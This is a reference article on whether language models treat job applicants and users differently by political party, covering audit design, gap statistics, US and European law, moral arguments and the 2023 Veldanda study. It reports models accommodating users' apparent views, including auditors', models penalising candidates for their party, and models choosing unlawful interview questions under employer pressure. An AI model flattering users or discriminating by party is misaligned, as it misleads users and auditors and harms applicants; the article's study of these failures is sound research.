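# Political affiliation as a protected attribute in language-model decisions

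## What the experiments test and how a gap is measured

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in response to instructions. Employers can use them to screen job applications, and people can ask them questions or make requests directly. In both settings, the model may receive information about the politics of the person its output affects, such as a résumé line about volunteering for a party or a remark about how the user votes. This reference is about whether such information changes the outcome.

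Political affiliation here means a stated tie to a party. It differs from ideology, a general leaning such as conservative or progressive, and from a view on a single issue. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic that must not affect a given decision under law or a moral rule. Race and sex are the standard examples in hiring, and most methods for detecting unequal treatment by models come from research on those two. Experiments that vary a candidate's party are scarce, and many tested models from 2023, so the conclusions depend heavily on the design of a few studies.

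Some résumé-screening experiments ask the model for a yes or no, and others ask for a score. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it one job posting and one candidate profile, and asked for a single word on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had models rate applicants for teaching jobs from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"), then counted everyone at or above a cutoff as selected. The choice of cutoff can change which group appears favored, even when the scores stay the same. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated 801 real applications to a Texas school district, Black and Hispanic applicants scored 5 more often than White applicants, White applicants scored 4 or above more often, and the groups were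 nearly level at 3 or above, though the estimates at the top of the scale were imprecise.

Employers with many applicants often want them ranked. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe a common method. Software converts the job description and each résumé into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and then ranks candidates by how close their résumés are to the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated this kind of screening. In a ranking, each candidate's result depends on the other candidates, so a small change in score may have no effect or may push someone off the shortlist.

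A model has more options when it responds to a user's request. It can answer in full, refuse to do what the user asked or to take the position requested, or shift its answer towards the user's own views, which is called accommodation (many researchers say sycophancy). Experiments on requests usually supply a persona, an invented identity given to the model as the user's, and hold the request fixed. Refusals give a yes-or-no outcome, so the measures below apply to them directly. A person or another model must first grade altered answers, and this grading introduces its own errors.

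### Three meanings of "political bias"

This report covers political bias only in the sense of treatment, where a model treats the same résumé or request differently because of the politics of the person behind it. "Political bias" can also mean the model's own opinions, which researchers measure by giving it a political questionnaire, or slant, as when its summary of a tax bill favours one side no matter who reads it.

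A model can have one of these properties without the others. A model that gives left-leaning answers to a questionnaire might still pass Democratic and Republican candidates at the same rate, and one with no measurable lean might mark down anyone who mentions a party. So a finding about opinions or slant is at most a reason to test for unequal treatment.

Measurements can also confuse a model's political opinions with how it treats people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that when researchers ask a model about politics, its answers partly follow the apparent views of whoever is asking. If that is right, some of what earlier questionnaires recorded as a model's opinion was accommodation of the questioner, which is a form of treatment.

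### The correspondence audit

The standard tool for detecting unequal treatment is the correspondence audit, an experiment in which researchers submit applications or requests that are identical except for the signal. The signal is the words that reveal an attribute, such as a first name or a line about party volunteering.

Social scientists developed the method because ordinary employment data could not show whether employers discriminate. A survey may show that Black workers earn less than White workers with similar schooling, but employers see things about applicants that the survey omits, and any of these might explain the difference. Some researchers instead sent matched pairs of actors to real job interviews. Critics pointed out that training cannot make two people identical, and that actors who know a study's purpose may let it affect their behavior. Written applications avoid both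 problems. British researchers were using them by 1970, though some early tests gave minority and majority candidates different educational backgrounds, so the candidates were not properly matched.

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the study that later work on language models copies most often. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They typically sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with African-American names.

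Because names were assigned to résumés at random, a difference in callbacks can be attributed to the names. The two groups of résumés were otherwise alike on average: 72% of each listed a college degree, and mean experience was 7.86 years in one group and 7.83 in the other. Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment in 2022 with about 83,000 applications to 108 very large firms, and Gao and colleagues used that design with a language model in place of the employer.

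Researchers can compare decisions more directly when a model replaces the employer. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages across different résumés. A model that starts every conversation afresh has no memory of the first version, so researchers can submit both versions of every résumé and compare the two decisions. Gao and colleagues also set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero so that differences within a pair would not come from random word sampling.

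The causal claim holds only if nothing except the signal changes. This is hard to ensure when a language model writes the résumés, because the model may also make the candidate sound slightly more or less able when it inserts the signal. Yashwant and colleagues try to prevent this by generating a neutral résumé first and adding the signal in a separate step, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. The models being tested must also recognize the signal. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. A line that names the Republican Party should pass such a check easily, but a subtler political cue might not.

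Even a clean audit measures only the effect of the signal, which is narrower than the effect of the attribute. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they had randomised names, not race, and checked separately whether employers were inferring social class from the names. They found little sign of it. A null result is also limited to the signal tested. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious markers from their real applications, the ratios between groups barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which also examines whether head-to-head résumé comparisons measure discrimination or just the response format, starts from similar findings about ethnicity in anonymised résumés. Political affiliation also has proxies, details that reveal an attribute without stating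 it, such as a college, a club or a region. A model could ignore an explicit mention of a party and still respond to these proxies.

### Measuring the difference

Suppose a researcher takes 100 résumés and makes two versions of each, one with a line about volunteering for the Democratic Party and one with the same line about the Republican Party. A model passes or rejects each of the 200.

| | Republican version passes | Republican version fails | Total |
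|---|---|---|---|
| **Democratic version passes** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Democratic version fails** | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| **Total** | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The decision gap is the rate of favourable decisions for one group minus the rate for the other, in percentage points. Here it is 60 − 54 = 6 points in favour of Democrats. Subtracting the two cells where the decisions differ, (10 − 4) / 100, gives the same number because the 86 résumés that received the same decision twice cancel out.

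The gap can be small even when party affects many individual decisions. In this example, 14 candidates would get a different result if they changed party, but the gap is only 6 points. If the split had been 10 and 10, the gap would be zero, even though 20 outcomes would depend on party. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, builds an audit around these individual flips because a rejected applicant contests one decision, not a group average.

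The selection-rate ratio is the lower pass rate divided by the higher. In the example it is 54 / 60 = 0.90. American regulators have long used this ratio in the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so 0.90 would be above the threshold. The ratio and the gap can rank the same findings differently. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap was 3.2 points, about half the gap in the example, but their ratio was 6.45 / 9.65 = 0.67, well below 0.80, because callbacks were rare for everyone.

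The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, so applying it to party extends it beyond its legal scope. Its legal standing is also weakening. OPM, the US government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines that contain the rule, citing a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 that found them unlawful and unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, has sent its own proposed withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that an agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and noted that the change would not bind other agencies. The ratio can still be used to describe what a model did, regardless of these changes.

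Neither number shows whether chance could have produced the difference. The usual check for paired decisions is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If party made no difference, each of the 14 résumés in those pairs would be equally likely to pass only as a Democrat or only as a Republican. The probability that 10 or more of them would pass only as a Democrat is 1,471 / 16,384, or about 0.09. Doubling it to include equally lopsided results the other way gives an exact two-sided *p* of about 0.18. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five, so 100 résumés are too few to conclude much.

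With ten times the data and the same proportions, the split pairs number 100 and 40. For large samples researchers use an approximation, where *b* and *c* are the two counts of split pairs:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 59² / 140 ≈ 24.9

That puts *p* far below 0.001. The gap is still 6 points and the ratio still 0.90, but the estimate is more precise. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 13 points with 100 résumés and from about 4 to 8 with 1,000. When a study reports "no significant difference" from a small sample, its results may therefore be compatible with a fairly large gap.

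The analysis should account for the pairing. If the researcher with 1,000 résumés compared 600 out of 1,000 with 540 out of 1,000 as separate groups, *p* would be about 0.007, a much weaker result from the same decisions. Yashwant and colleagues criticize general-purpose fairness software for having no place for paired data. The extra data must also be independent, so ten rewordings of the same 100 résumés don't count as 1,000 résumés. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs for each job posting, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole postings.

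Their audit gives a sense of how large a sample is needed to measure small effects. Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed only the White-named profile in 953 and only the Black-named profile in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In a set of 100 résumés, that gap would be about two candidates.

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups in how often suitable candidates are accepted. Suppose that 60 of the 100 résumés in the example suit the job, and that 56 of those pass when the candidate is a Democrat and 50 when the candidate is a Republican. The equal opportunity gap is then 93.3% − 83.3% = 10 points. Of the 40 unsuitable résumés, 4 pass under each affiliation, so they show no gap. The overall gap of 6 points therefore comes entirely from the model rejecting more of the suitable candidates when they are Republicans, which the overall figure alone would not reveal.

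The difficulty is knowing who is suitable. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used the job category attached to each résumé in a public collection as the right answer. This is workable, but it falls well short of showing who would do the job well. The decision gap needs no such label, because the two versions of an application in a correspondence audit are equally qualified by design.

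### Why two party versions are not enough

Comparing Democrats only with Republicans does not show how either group fares against candidates whose résumés don't mention politics. Several quite different models could produce the 6-point gap in the example. Each row below gives invented pass rates, in percent, for four versions of the same résumés.

| No added line | Non-political volunteering | Democratic volunteering | Republican volunteering | What the model does |
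|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 54 | Penalises Republicans only |
| 54 | 54 | 60 | 54 | Favours Democrats only |
| 75 | 75 | 60 | 54 | Penalises any mention of a party, Republicans more |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 54 | Rewards volunteering, but gives Republicans less credit |

A researcher with only the two party columns would report the same result four times. In the third row, the researcher would miss most of the effect, since the penalty for mentioning any party is 15 points and the difference between the parties is 6. Such a penalty is quite plausible, because résumés rarely mention a party and a model might treat doing so as poor judgement, whichever party it is. If the penalty were equal for both parties, the audit would find no gap, even though every candidate who disclosed a party was penalized.

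The fourth row shows why the test needs a version with non-political volunteering, since volunteering is itself a credential. Bertrand and Mullainathan used it to strengthen résumés in their study, where 79% of the stronger résumés listed volunteer experience, against 3% of the weaker ones. The Republican line in the fourth row seems to help by 4 points compared with a blank résumé, but it hurts by 6 points compared with ordinary volunteering. Bertrand and Mullainathan signalled race through names rather than membership of a minority organisation because they felt that such affiliations might convey more than race. A line about party volunteering may also convey more than politics, such as energy, indiscretion, or the candidate's age or home region, and a control version can remove only the part that other volunteering shares. The control line should match the party line in length, position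 and apparent commitment, and its cause should be as politically neutral as possible, since many charities have political associations.

Veldanda and colleagues compared résumés with and without a line about parental leave or pregnancy, but for politics they compared only Democrat with Republican. Yashwant and colleagues included a neutral baseline alongside nine variants, but they did not vary politics. One of their borderline warnings was for the neutral baseline itself, so a worrying number for a variant does not necessarily come from the signal.

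Tests of how models respond to user requests need the same controls. A refusal rate for self-described Republicans is hard to interpret without the rates for users who don't mention their politics and users who mention some other personal detail irrelevant to the request.

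## Whether political affiliation counts as a protected attribute

A correspondence audit can show that a model passes more Democrats than Republicans. Whether that breaks a rule depends on where the job is and who makes the decision. American federal law lets private employers reject an applicant for belonging to a party, while the District of Columbia forbids it. These are the main general rules:

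| Rule | What it protects | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Employers with at least 15 staff, employment agencies, unions |
| Federal civil service law (US) | Political affiliation, among other things | Federal officials with power over personnel decisions |
| D.C. Human Rights Act | Belonging to or endorsing a party, among other things | Employers, employment agencies, unions, providers of goods and services |
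| California Labor Code 1101, 1102 and 98.6 | Political activity and affiliation | Employers |
| New York Labor Law 201-d | Running for office, campaigning, political fund-raising | Employers and employment agencies |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 14 | Political or other opinion, together with another Convention right | States |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Political or any other opinion | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law |
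| GDPR, Article 9 | Personal data that reveal political opinions | Organisations that use the data, and vendors that process it for them |
| ILO Convention 111 | Political opinion | States that have ratified it |

### The United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, it bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The only party named in that section is the Communist Party, in a clause that removes protection from its members. Under the clause, nothing an employer does to a party member counts as an unlawful employment practice. Read literally, this would permit even race discrimination against a Communist. The clause also covers organisations that a federal board had ordered to register as Communist.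 That board closed in 1973, but the clause is still in the code.

Title VII can indirectly restrict a model that penalizes applicants for their party. Black Americans vote heavily Democratic, so a model that scores Democrats lower may reject a larger share of Black applicants. If an applicant proves this, the employer must show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Congress wrote this test into the statute, so agencies cannot abolish it by withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. But the claim is about race, so it wouldn't help a White Democrat whom the model rejected for the same reason.

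Federal jobs have direct protection. The civil service statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, forbids officials to discriminate "for or against" an applicant on the basis of political affiliation where a law, rule or regulation prohibits it. This covers favouring a party's members as well as penalising them. The Office of Special Counsel investigates complaints, and its *Prohibited Personnel Practices Overview* gives the example of a supervisor who lowers an employee's appraisal after learning that the employee belongs to the Green Party.

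The First Amendment protects public employees more broadly, including those of states and cities. In outline, the Supreme Court's decisions in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) and *Branti v. Finkel* (1980) allow a government to insist on a party only where affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively. *Political Discrimination in New York*, a guide by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, describes the resulting case law as complex. The rule doesn't apply to private employers, because the First Amendment restrains only government.

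The District of Columbia has the clearest protection for private-sector applicants. The Code of the District of Columbia's *§ 2–1402.11. Prohibitions* forbids employers to reject anyone "wholly or partially" because of actual or perceived political affiliation. Including perceived affiliation matters for language models because they might wrongly infer a candidate's party from a college or club. The Code's *Chapter 14. Human Rights* defines political affiliation narrowly, as belonging to or endorsing a political party. A general conservative or progressive leaning doesn't count unless the employer takes it as a sign of party affiliation.

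California's protection is older and less direct. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1101*, which dates from 1937, forbids employers to adopt any rule or policy that keeps employees out of politics or controls their political activities or affiliations. Section 1102, in Justia's *2009 California Labor Code* (2009), forbids employers to influence employees' political activity by threatening to dismiss them. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists both among the laws the state's Labor Commissioner enforces.

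Those two sections mention only employees. Section 98.6 extends them to applicants, and under the version in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 98.6* (2024), someone refused a job for protected political conduct is entitled to the job and to lost wages. A rejected applicant might still have trouble showing that the employer had a "rule, regulation, or policy". One manager's dislike of Republicans may not amount to a policy. A screening model that marks down every Republican résumé looks more like one, although an employer unaware of the effect could argue that it never adopted one.

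New York protects certain political activities, namely running for office, campaigning for a candidate, and raising funds for a candidate, party or advocacy group, according to the current text of section 201-d in the New York State Senate's *Discrimination against the engagement in certain activities*. The activity must be legal and take place outside working hours and away from the employer's premises. The list does not include party membership alone. A broader definition of "political matters" in the same section includes the decision to join a party, but it applies to employees who refuse to attend an employer's political meetings.

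The wording of the political signal in an audit affects whether the result would matter under New York law. "Canvassed for a Democratic Senate candidate" describes a protected activity, but "registered Democrat" probably does not. The law also does not protect activity that creates a material conflict with the employer's business interests, which leaves employers some room to argue that an activity is unprotected.

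Legislators wrote these laws mainly with employers in mind. A company that sells screening software is not usually the applicant's employer, but it might still be liable. D.C.'s definition of an employer includes anyone acting in the employer's interest, directly or indirectly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that an applicant could pursue discrimination claims against a software vendor as the employers' agent, but rejected the argument that the vendor was an employment agency. That case concerns race, age and disability, so the ruling would help applicants claiming political discrimination only where a law protects political affiliation.

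*Section 2-1402.31* of the D.C. Code forbids denying people the full and equal enjoyment of goods and services because of their political affiliation. It applies to anyone who provides a service to a person in the District, whether or not the provider has premises there or charges for the service. On its face, that covers a free online chatbot that refuses Republicans' requests and fulfils the same requests from Democrats. A developer would probably argue that the chatbot's replies are speech, which raises constitutional questions that the statute does not settle.

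### Europe and international agreements

European human rights law explicitly prohibits discrimination based on political opinion, but mostly places duties on states. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, quoted in the Council of Europe's *Prohibition of discrimination*, lists "political or other opinion" next to sex, race and religion. This is broader than D.C.'s definition, since an opinion need not involve a party. However, a complainant can invoke Article 14 only by connecting the discrimination to something else the Convention protects, such as freedom of expression or association.

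A private company's worker can sometimes bring a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights against a state that failed to protect them from political discrimination by their employer. In *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012), a private company had dismissed a bus driver after he won a council seat for the far-right British National Party. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his freedom of association, because British law gave recently hired workers no way to challenge a dismissal based on political opinion or affiliation.

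Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar list. But the 2000 EU directive that covers private employers protects only religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. If a private company rejects an applicant over politics, the applicant's protection therefore depends largely on national law. France's labour code, for instance, prohibits discrimination based on political opinions.

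Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids organisations to process personal data revealing political opinions, whatever decision follows. Exceptions include explicit consent and data the person has plainly made public. An employer that has a model sort applicants by likely party could break the rule without rejecting anyone. The case is harder when an applicant mentions party work on a résumé, because sending it to one employer may not count as making its contents public.

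Convention 111 of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, defines discrimination in employment to include distinctions based on political opinion. It makes an exception for distinctions based on the inherent requirements of a particular job (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). States that ratify the convention must pursue equality through their own laws and policies, but the United States has not ratified it.

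### Rules written for AI

In hiring, the EU's AI Act mainly regulates how systems treat people rather than what models write. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must check training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and employers using the systems must arrange human oversight. Because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects political opinion, these checks should arguably cover bias against candidates because of their party. The Act's original timetable applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act separately bans systems that infer political opinions from biometric data, such as a face.

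Texas's AI act, which took effect in January 2026, adds little protection for political affiliation. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and it takes its protected classes from existing civil rights law. An unequal outcome is not enough on its own to prove intent. The rule would not cover a model that learned a bias against one party from its training data, because no one intended the bias and civil rights law generally does not protect party affiliation.

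Other recent American rules also rely on existing lists of protected attributes. California's 2025 regulations on automated hiring decisions apply the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and an Illinois law in force since January 2026 applies that state's Human Rights Act. Neither act lists political affiliation.

The US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns model output. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it affects developers through their government contracts. It is aimed at developers deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, and it sets no test for whether a model treats Republican and Democratic applicants alike. A government office whose screening model marked down one party's volunteers would come into conflict with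 the civil service statute before the order.

### Whether models follow employment law

A legal rule restrains a screening model only if the model, or someone supervising it, applies the rule. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested how well models follow US employment law when preparing for job interviews. Each of 18 models acted as a hiring manager at a company with 50 employees and chose 25 questions from a bank of 200. The researchers had classified 50 of the 200 as unlawful, such as "Are you pregnant?" and "What is your religious affiliation?", so a random selection would be 25% unlawful on average.

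Given only a job title, duties and working conditions, every model stayed at or below 6.6%. The researchers then added memos that put pressure on the model, including a supposed company policy that required candidates to be assessed on personal matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning switched off, went from no unlawful questions to 63.4%, far worse than random choice. Human resources professionals given the same task rose from 1.2% to 11.6%. Newer models often did better. When the pressure came from an insurer's demands, GPT-4o-mini chose 41.7% unlawful questions and GPT-5.4 chose 0.6%.

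Telling the models to obey the law and naming the relevant statutes prevented most of the violations under the policy memo. Adding the full legal text made little difference, so most models seem to have learned the federal rules already but fail to apply them when an employer's instructions conflict with them.

None of HireWatch's 200 questions concerns politics. Nghiem and colleagues drew the unlawful ones from four federal statutes and left out state and local law, so they had no legal basis for including a question about party. A model could therefore score perfectly and still ask an applicant in Washington which party she supports. An instruction to follow federal employment law might not prevent this. The model would need to know where the job is and which local rules apply, and HireWatch did not test that.

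Nine attorneys checked the question bank's federal classifications and agreed with 86.7% of the "unlawful" labels. Most disagreements were about whether asking a question breaks the law or is only evidence of discriminatory intent. A question about political affiliation would raise the same problem in D.C., where the ban applies to decisions based on it.

### The moral argument

The law's silence in many places doesn't settle whether a party penalty is wrong. A moral rule can make political affiliation a protected attribute too, and the case for such a rule runs roughly as follows:

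1. Employers should choose between applicants on grounds that bear on the work.
2. Party affiliation has no bearing on most jobs.
3. People who expect their party to cost them jobs will hide it or stay out of politics.
4. Democratic politics depends on people being free to take part.
5. People choose their party, but they can also choose or leave a religion, and choice does not make religious discrimination acceptable.
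6. So for most jobs, employers should not count party affiliation against an applicant.

Being irrelevant to a decision is not enough to make political affiliation a protected attribute. Liking jazz is also irrelevant to most jobs, yet most discrimination law doesn't cover such tastes. (New York is an exception, since section 201-d protects lawful off-duty hobbies as well as political activity.) Party differs because penalizing it can damage political freedom. Whether it does is partly an empirical question and depends on what applicants believe. A small penalty that nobody notices would not deter anyone from political volunteering, but a widely reported one might, even if the reports were wrong.

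Religion is a protected attribute even though people can change it, so the fact that people can change party does not rule out protecting political affiliation. The argument for protection is that people should not be pressured to change. The comparison with religion is weaker in other respects. Many believers regard their religious duties as binding in a way that few people regard a party platform. Parties also seek power over everyone else, so a colleague might feel more entitled to object to someone's party than to their prayers. The comparison therefore leaves open how strong the protection for political affiliation should be.

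Title VII protects religion less strictly than race. It lets an employer require a particular religion where this is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business, but has no such exception for race. Political affiliation would fit better with religion than with race, since some jobs call for particular political commitments.

Employers can also appeal to their own freedom of association. This claim is strong for a group that exists to promote a cause but weak for an ordinary business such as a warehouse. It also requires that the employer chose to reject people for their politics. If screening software marks down Republicans and nobody asked for that, the employer has not exercised its freedom of association by rejecting them.

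Another objection is that affiliation can be evidence of how someone will behave. For a small party that endorses violence, it may be quite good evidence. For the two main American parties, each with tens of millions of voters, it is a poor guide to whether an applicant will be honest or get on with colleagues. The Code of the District of Columbia excludes most reasoning of this kind, because it does not let an employer establish business necessity by pointing to stereotypes, comparisons between groups, or the preferences of co-workers and customers.

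### Hard cases

The easiest preference to justify is a Republican Senate campaign's preference for a Republican press secretary, because the job consists of arguing for the party. D.C. law allows political organisations to prefer people of the same political persuasion in order to promote their principles. The wording is not limited to jobs with political content, so it might also cover the campaign's accountant. Party commitment is much less relevant to that job, so the employer would have to rely on freedom of association. An audit that used campaign jobs would need to expect a decision gap in favour of applicants who share the employer's politics.

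Teaching is a harder case because teachers influence children. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), Lower Saxony had dismissed a secondary school teacher for her activity in the German Communist Party. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for her by ten votes to nine. Nobody had shown that she tried to indoctrinate her pupils, and her school had been satisfied with her work. The reasoning suggests that schools should judge teachers by their conduct in the classroom. A résumé screener usually has no evidence of that conduct, so a model that rejects a teacher because her résumé lists a party is relying on the affiliation alone.

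Affiliation carries more weight when a police applicant belongs to an extremist party, because officers can use force and the public has to trust them to use it impartially. If the party calls for denying some residents their rights, membership bears directly on the job. California's section 98.6 exempts law enforcement agencies from some of its remedies for applicants. Hungary went further and banned police officers from joining any party, which the European Court of Human Rights upheld in *Rekvényi v. Hungary* (1999). A ban on joining any party protects neutrality without favouring one side, whereas excluding only members of extremist parties requires someone to decide which parties are extreme. A screening model is poorly suited to making that decision because it might also exclude members of lawful parties that it merely associates with extremism.

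Party work that is also relevant experience causes the most trouble for measurement. Someone who ran a party's regional office has managed staff and a budget, and an employer may reasonably give credit for that. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, offer a way to separate acceptable from unacceptable influences, although they tested only gender and race. They divide the total effect of an attribute on a résumé's score into three parts:

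total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The direct effect is the change in an applicant's score when only the attribute changes. The attribute can also affect the score through qualifications (education and work experience) or proxies (name and address). Because qualifications and proxies can influence each other, the size of each indirect effect depends on which one changes first, so the researchers average over both orders. They consider effects through qualifications potentially permissible under the legal idea of business necessity, and effects through proxies impermissible.

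In one study, language models, including some that read images, scored 60,884 synthetic résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés covered five occupations and were built from US population statistics. In 53 of 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and attribute, qualifications and proxies both had a detectable effect. In 6, a direct effect and an indirect one cancelled out, leaving no detectable total effect. The same could happen with party affiliation. If Republicans in an applicant pool had experience worth 5 extra points and the model deducted 5 points for being Republican, average scores would be equal and would not reveal the penalty.

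The classification of routes as permissible or impermissible is less certain than the arithmetic. Education is not automatically a legitimate ground. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a high school diploma requirement because the employer had not shown that it related to the jobs. An address can be a legitimate ground if the job requires living nearby. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the categories can change with the setting.

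Party work does not fit either category neatly, because the same line of a résumé shows both the applicant's experience and their politics. A correspondence audit can separate the two if it describes identical duties for both parties, such as managing 40 volunteers and the same budget. For most jobs, any remaining gap between the parties' applicants would be hard to justify. A lobbying firm that needs contacts among Republican legislators is an exception, because having worked for that party is part of the qualification.

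## Résumé experiments that state the candidate's party

Most of the direct evidence on how language models treat candidates from different parties comes from one experiment by Veldanda and colleagues, published in October 2023. Developers have since replaced every model it tested, so its results don't show what an employer would get today. It still merits a close reading because researchers continue to cite it as evidence of party bias, and its appendix complicates the usual summary.

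### The 2023 design

Veldanda and colleagues started with a public collection of 2,484 anonymised résumés, scraped from a careers website and sorted into 24 job categories. They used the 334 résumés in IT, teaching and construction, where women hold very different shares of the jobs (about 27%, 73% and 4%). They gave each résumé four names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists, to present it as a White woman's, a White man's, a Black woman's and a Black man's.

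Veldanda and colleagues added one personal detail at a time to these résumés. Some versions mentioned parental leave or a current pregnancy. Others included a political line such as "I am proud to actively support the Democratic Party through my volunteer work", or the same line with the Republican Party. The researchers acknowledged that applicants rarely write this, but they described it as a stress test and pointed out that hiring software might gather the same information from an applicant's social media.

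The main models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and the first version of Anthropic's Claude. Each was prompted for a yes-or-no answer on whether a résumé was appropriate for a job category. The résumé's original label determined the correct answer, so a teacher's résumé should get a yes for teaching and a no for construction.

The main measure was the equal opportunity gap, the difference between the two parties' résumé versions in how often the model said yes to the résumé's true category. Veldanda and colleagues flagged a gap as large if it exceeded 15% of the higher rate. If the higher rate is 80%, the gap must exceed 12 percentage points to count as large, but if it is 40%, the gap need only exceed 6. The lower rate must therefore be at least 85% of the higher one to avoid being flagged, which is slightly stricter than the 80% in the four-fifths rule. They also used Fisher's exact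 test to check whether chance could explain the gap.

### Results by model

GPT-3.5 and Bard were good at the task, and about 94% of their answers were correct. Claude managed 68%. That is poor, because each category held about a third of the résumés and a model that always answered no would have scored about 67%. (Claude was not doing that, since a model that always says no shows no gaps.)

None of the three had a detectable race or gender gap, but two had a large party gap. The table gives the equal opportunity gaps between the Democratic and Republican versions in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps. The table includes three models from the appendix: Claude 2 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

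| Model | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (first version) | 47.1* | 38.7* | 33.9* |
| Claude 2 | 6.6* | 6.5* | 8.2* |
| GPT-3.5 | Not significant | 30* | Not significant |
| Bard | 1.6 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.4 | 3.9 | 6.5* |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The first Claude favoured Democrats in all three job categories, and the pattern extended to other jobs. When Veldanda and colleagues ran all 24 categories, Claude's party gap was significant in 23 and above 30 points in 18. The largest gap was 47.5 points, for accountants.

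Bard had no significant party gaps in the three main categories, but it had four across all 24: 15.9 points in apparel, 15.0 in the arts, 12.7 in fitness and 6.8 in banking. Chance alone would produce about one significant gap in 24 tests, so four is weak evidence that party affected Bard's output. The tables list the sizes of the gaps but not their directions, so the gaps for Bard, Claude 2 and Llama 2 could favour either party.

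Claude 2's party gaps were much smaller than the first Claude's. Its pregnancy gap in IT barely changed, at 26 points compared with 28, so Claude 2 still responded to lines added to a résumé. Since party gaps can evidently shrink this much between two versions of the same product, today's Claude models may not share the 2023 result.

The larger Llama 2 had gaps of 2 points or less on every attribute, including pregnancy. This result is harder to interpret, because the model could be treating everyone fairly or giving almost every résumé the same answer.

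GPT-3.5's gap for teaching seems to extend to unsuitable candidates. The appendix reports equalized odds, which adds the gap among suitable résumés to the gap among unsuitable ones, regardless of direction. For GPT-3.5 and teaching, the sum is 59 points. If 30 of those come from real teachers, about 29 come from IT and construction workers whom the model considered for teaching jobs.

Had both gaps favoured Democrats, the decision gap over all the résumés would have been about 29 points as well. The published figure is 10.8. Teachers made up about 31% of the résumés, so the numbers fit only if the two gaps ran in opposite directions:

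0.31 × 30 − 0.69 × 29 ≈ −11

On this reading, GPT-3.5 favoured Democrats for teaching jobs only among the real teachers, and accepted more Republicans among everyone else and overall. The model looks more like it got worse at recognising teachers when the résumé mentioned the Republican Party than like it preferred Democrats. This would still have harmed Republican teachers.

GPT-3.5 also had a decision gap of 20.8 points in construction, but its equal opportunity gap there was not significant, so most of the decision gap must come from résumés that belonged to other categories. Claude's decision gaps were 21.9 points in IT, 16.3 in teaching and 14.4 in construction, and the same arithmetic shows that it favoured Democrats among both suitable and unsuitable résumés.

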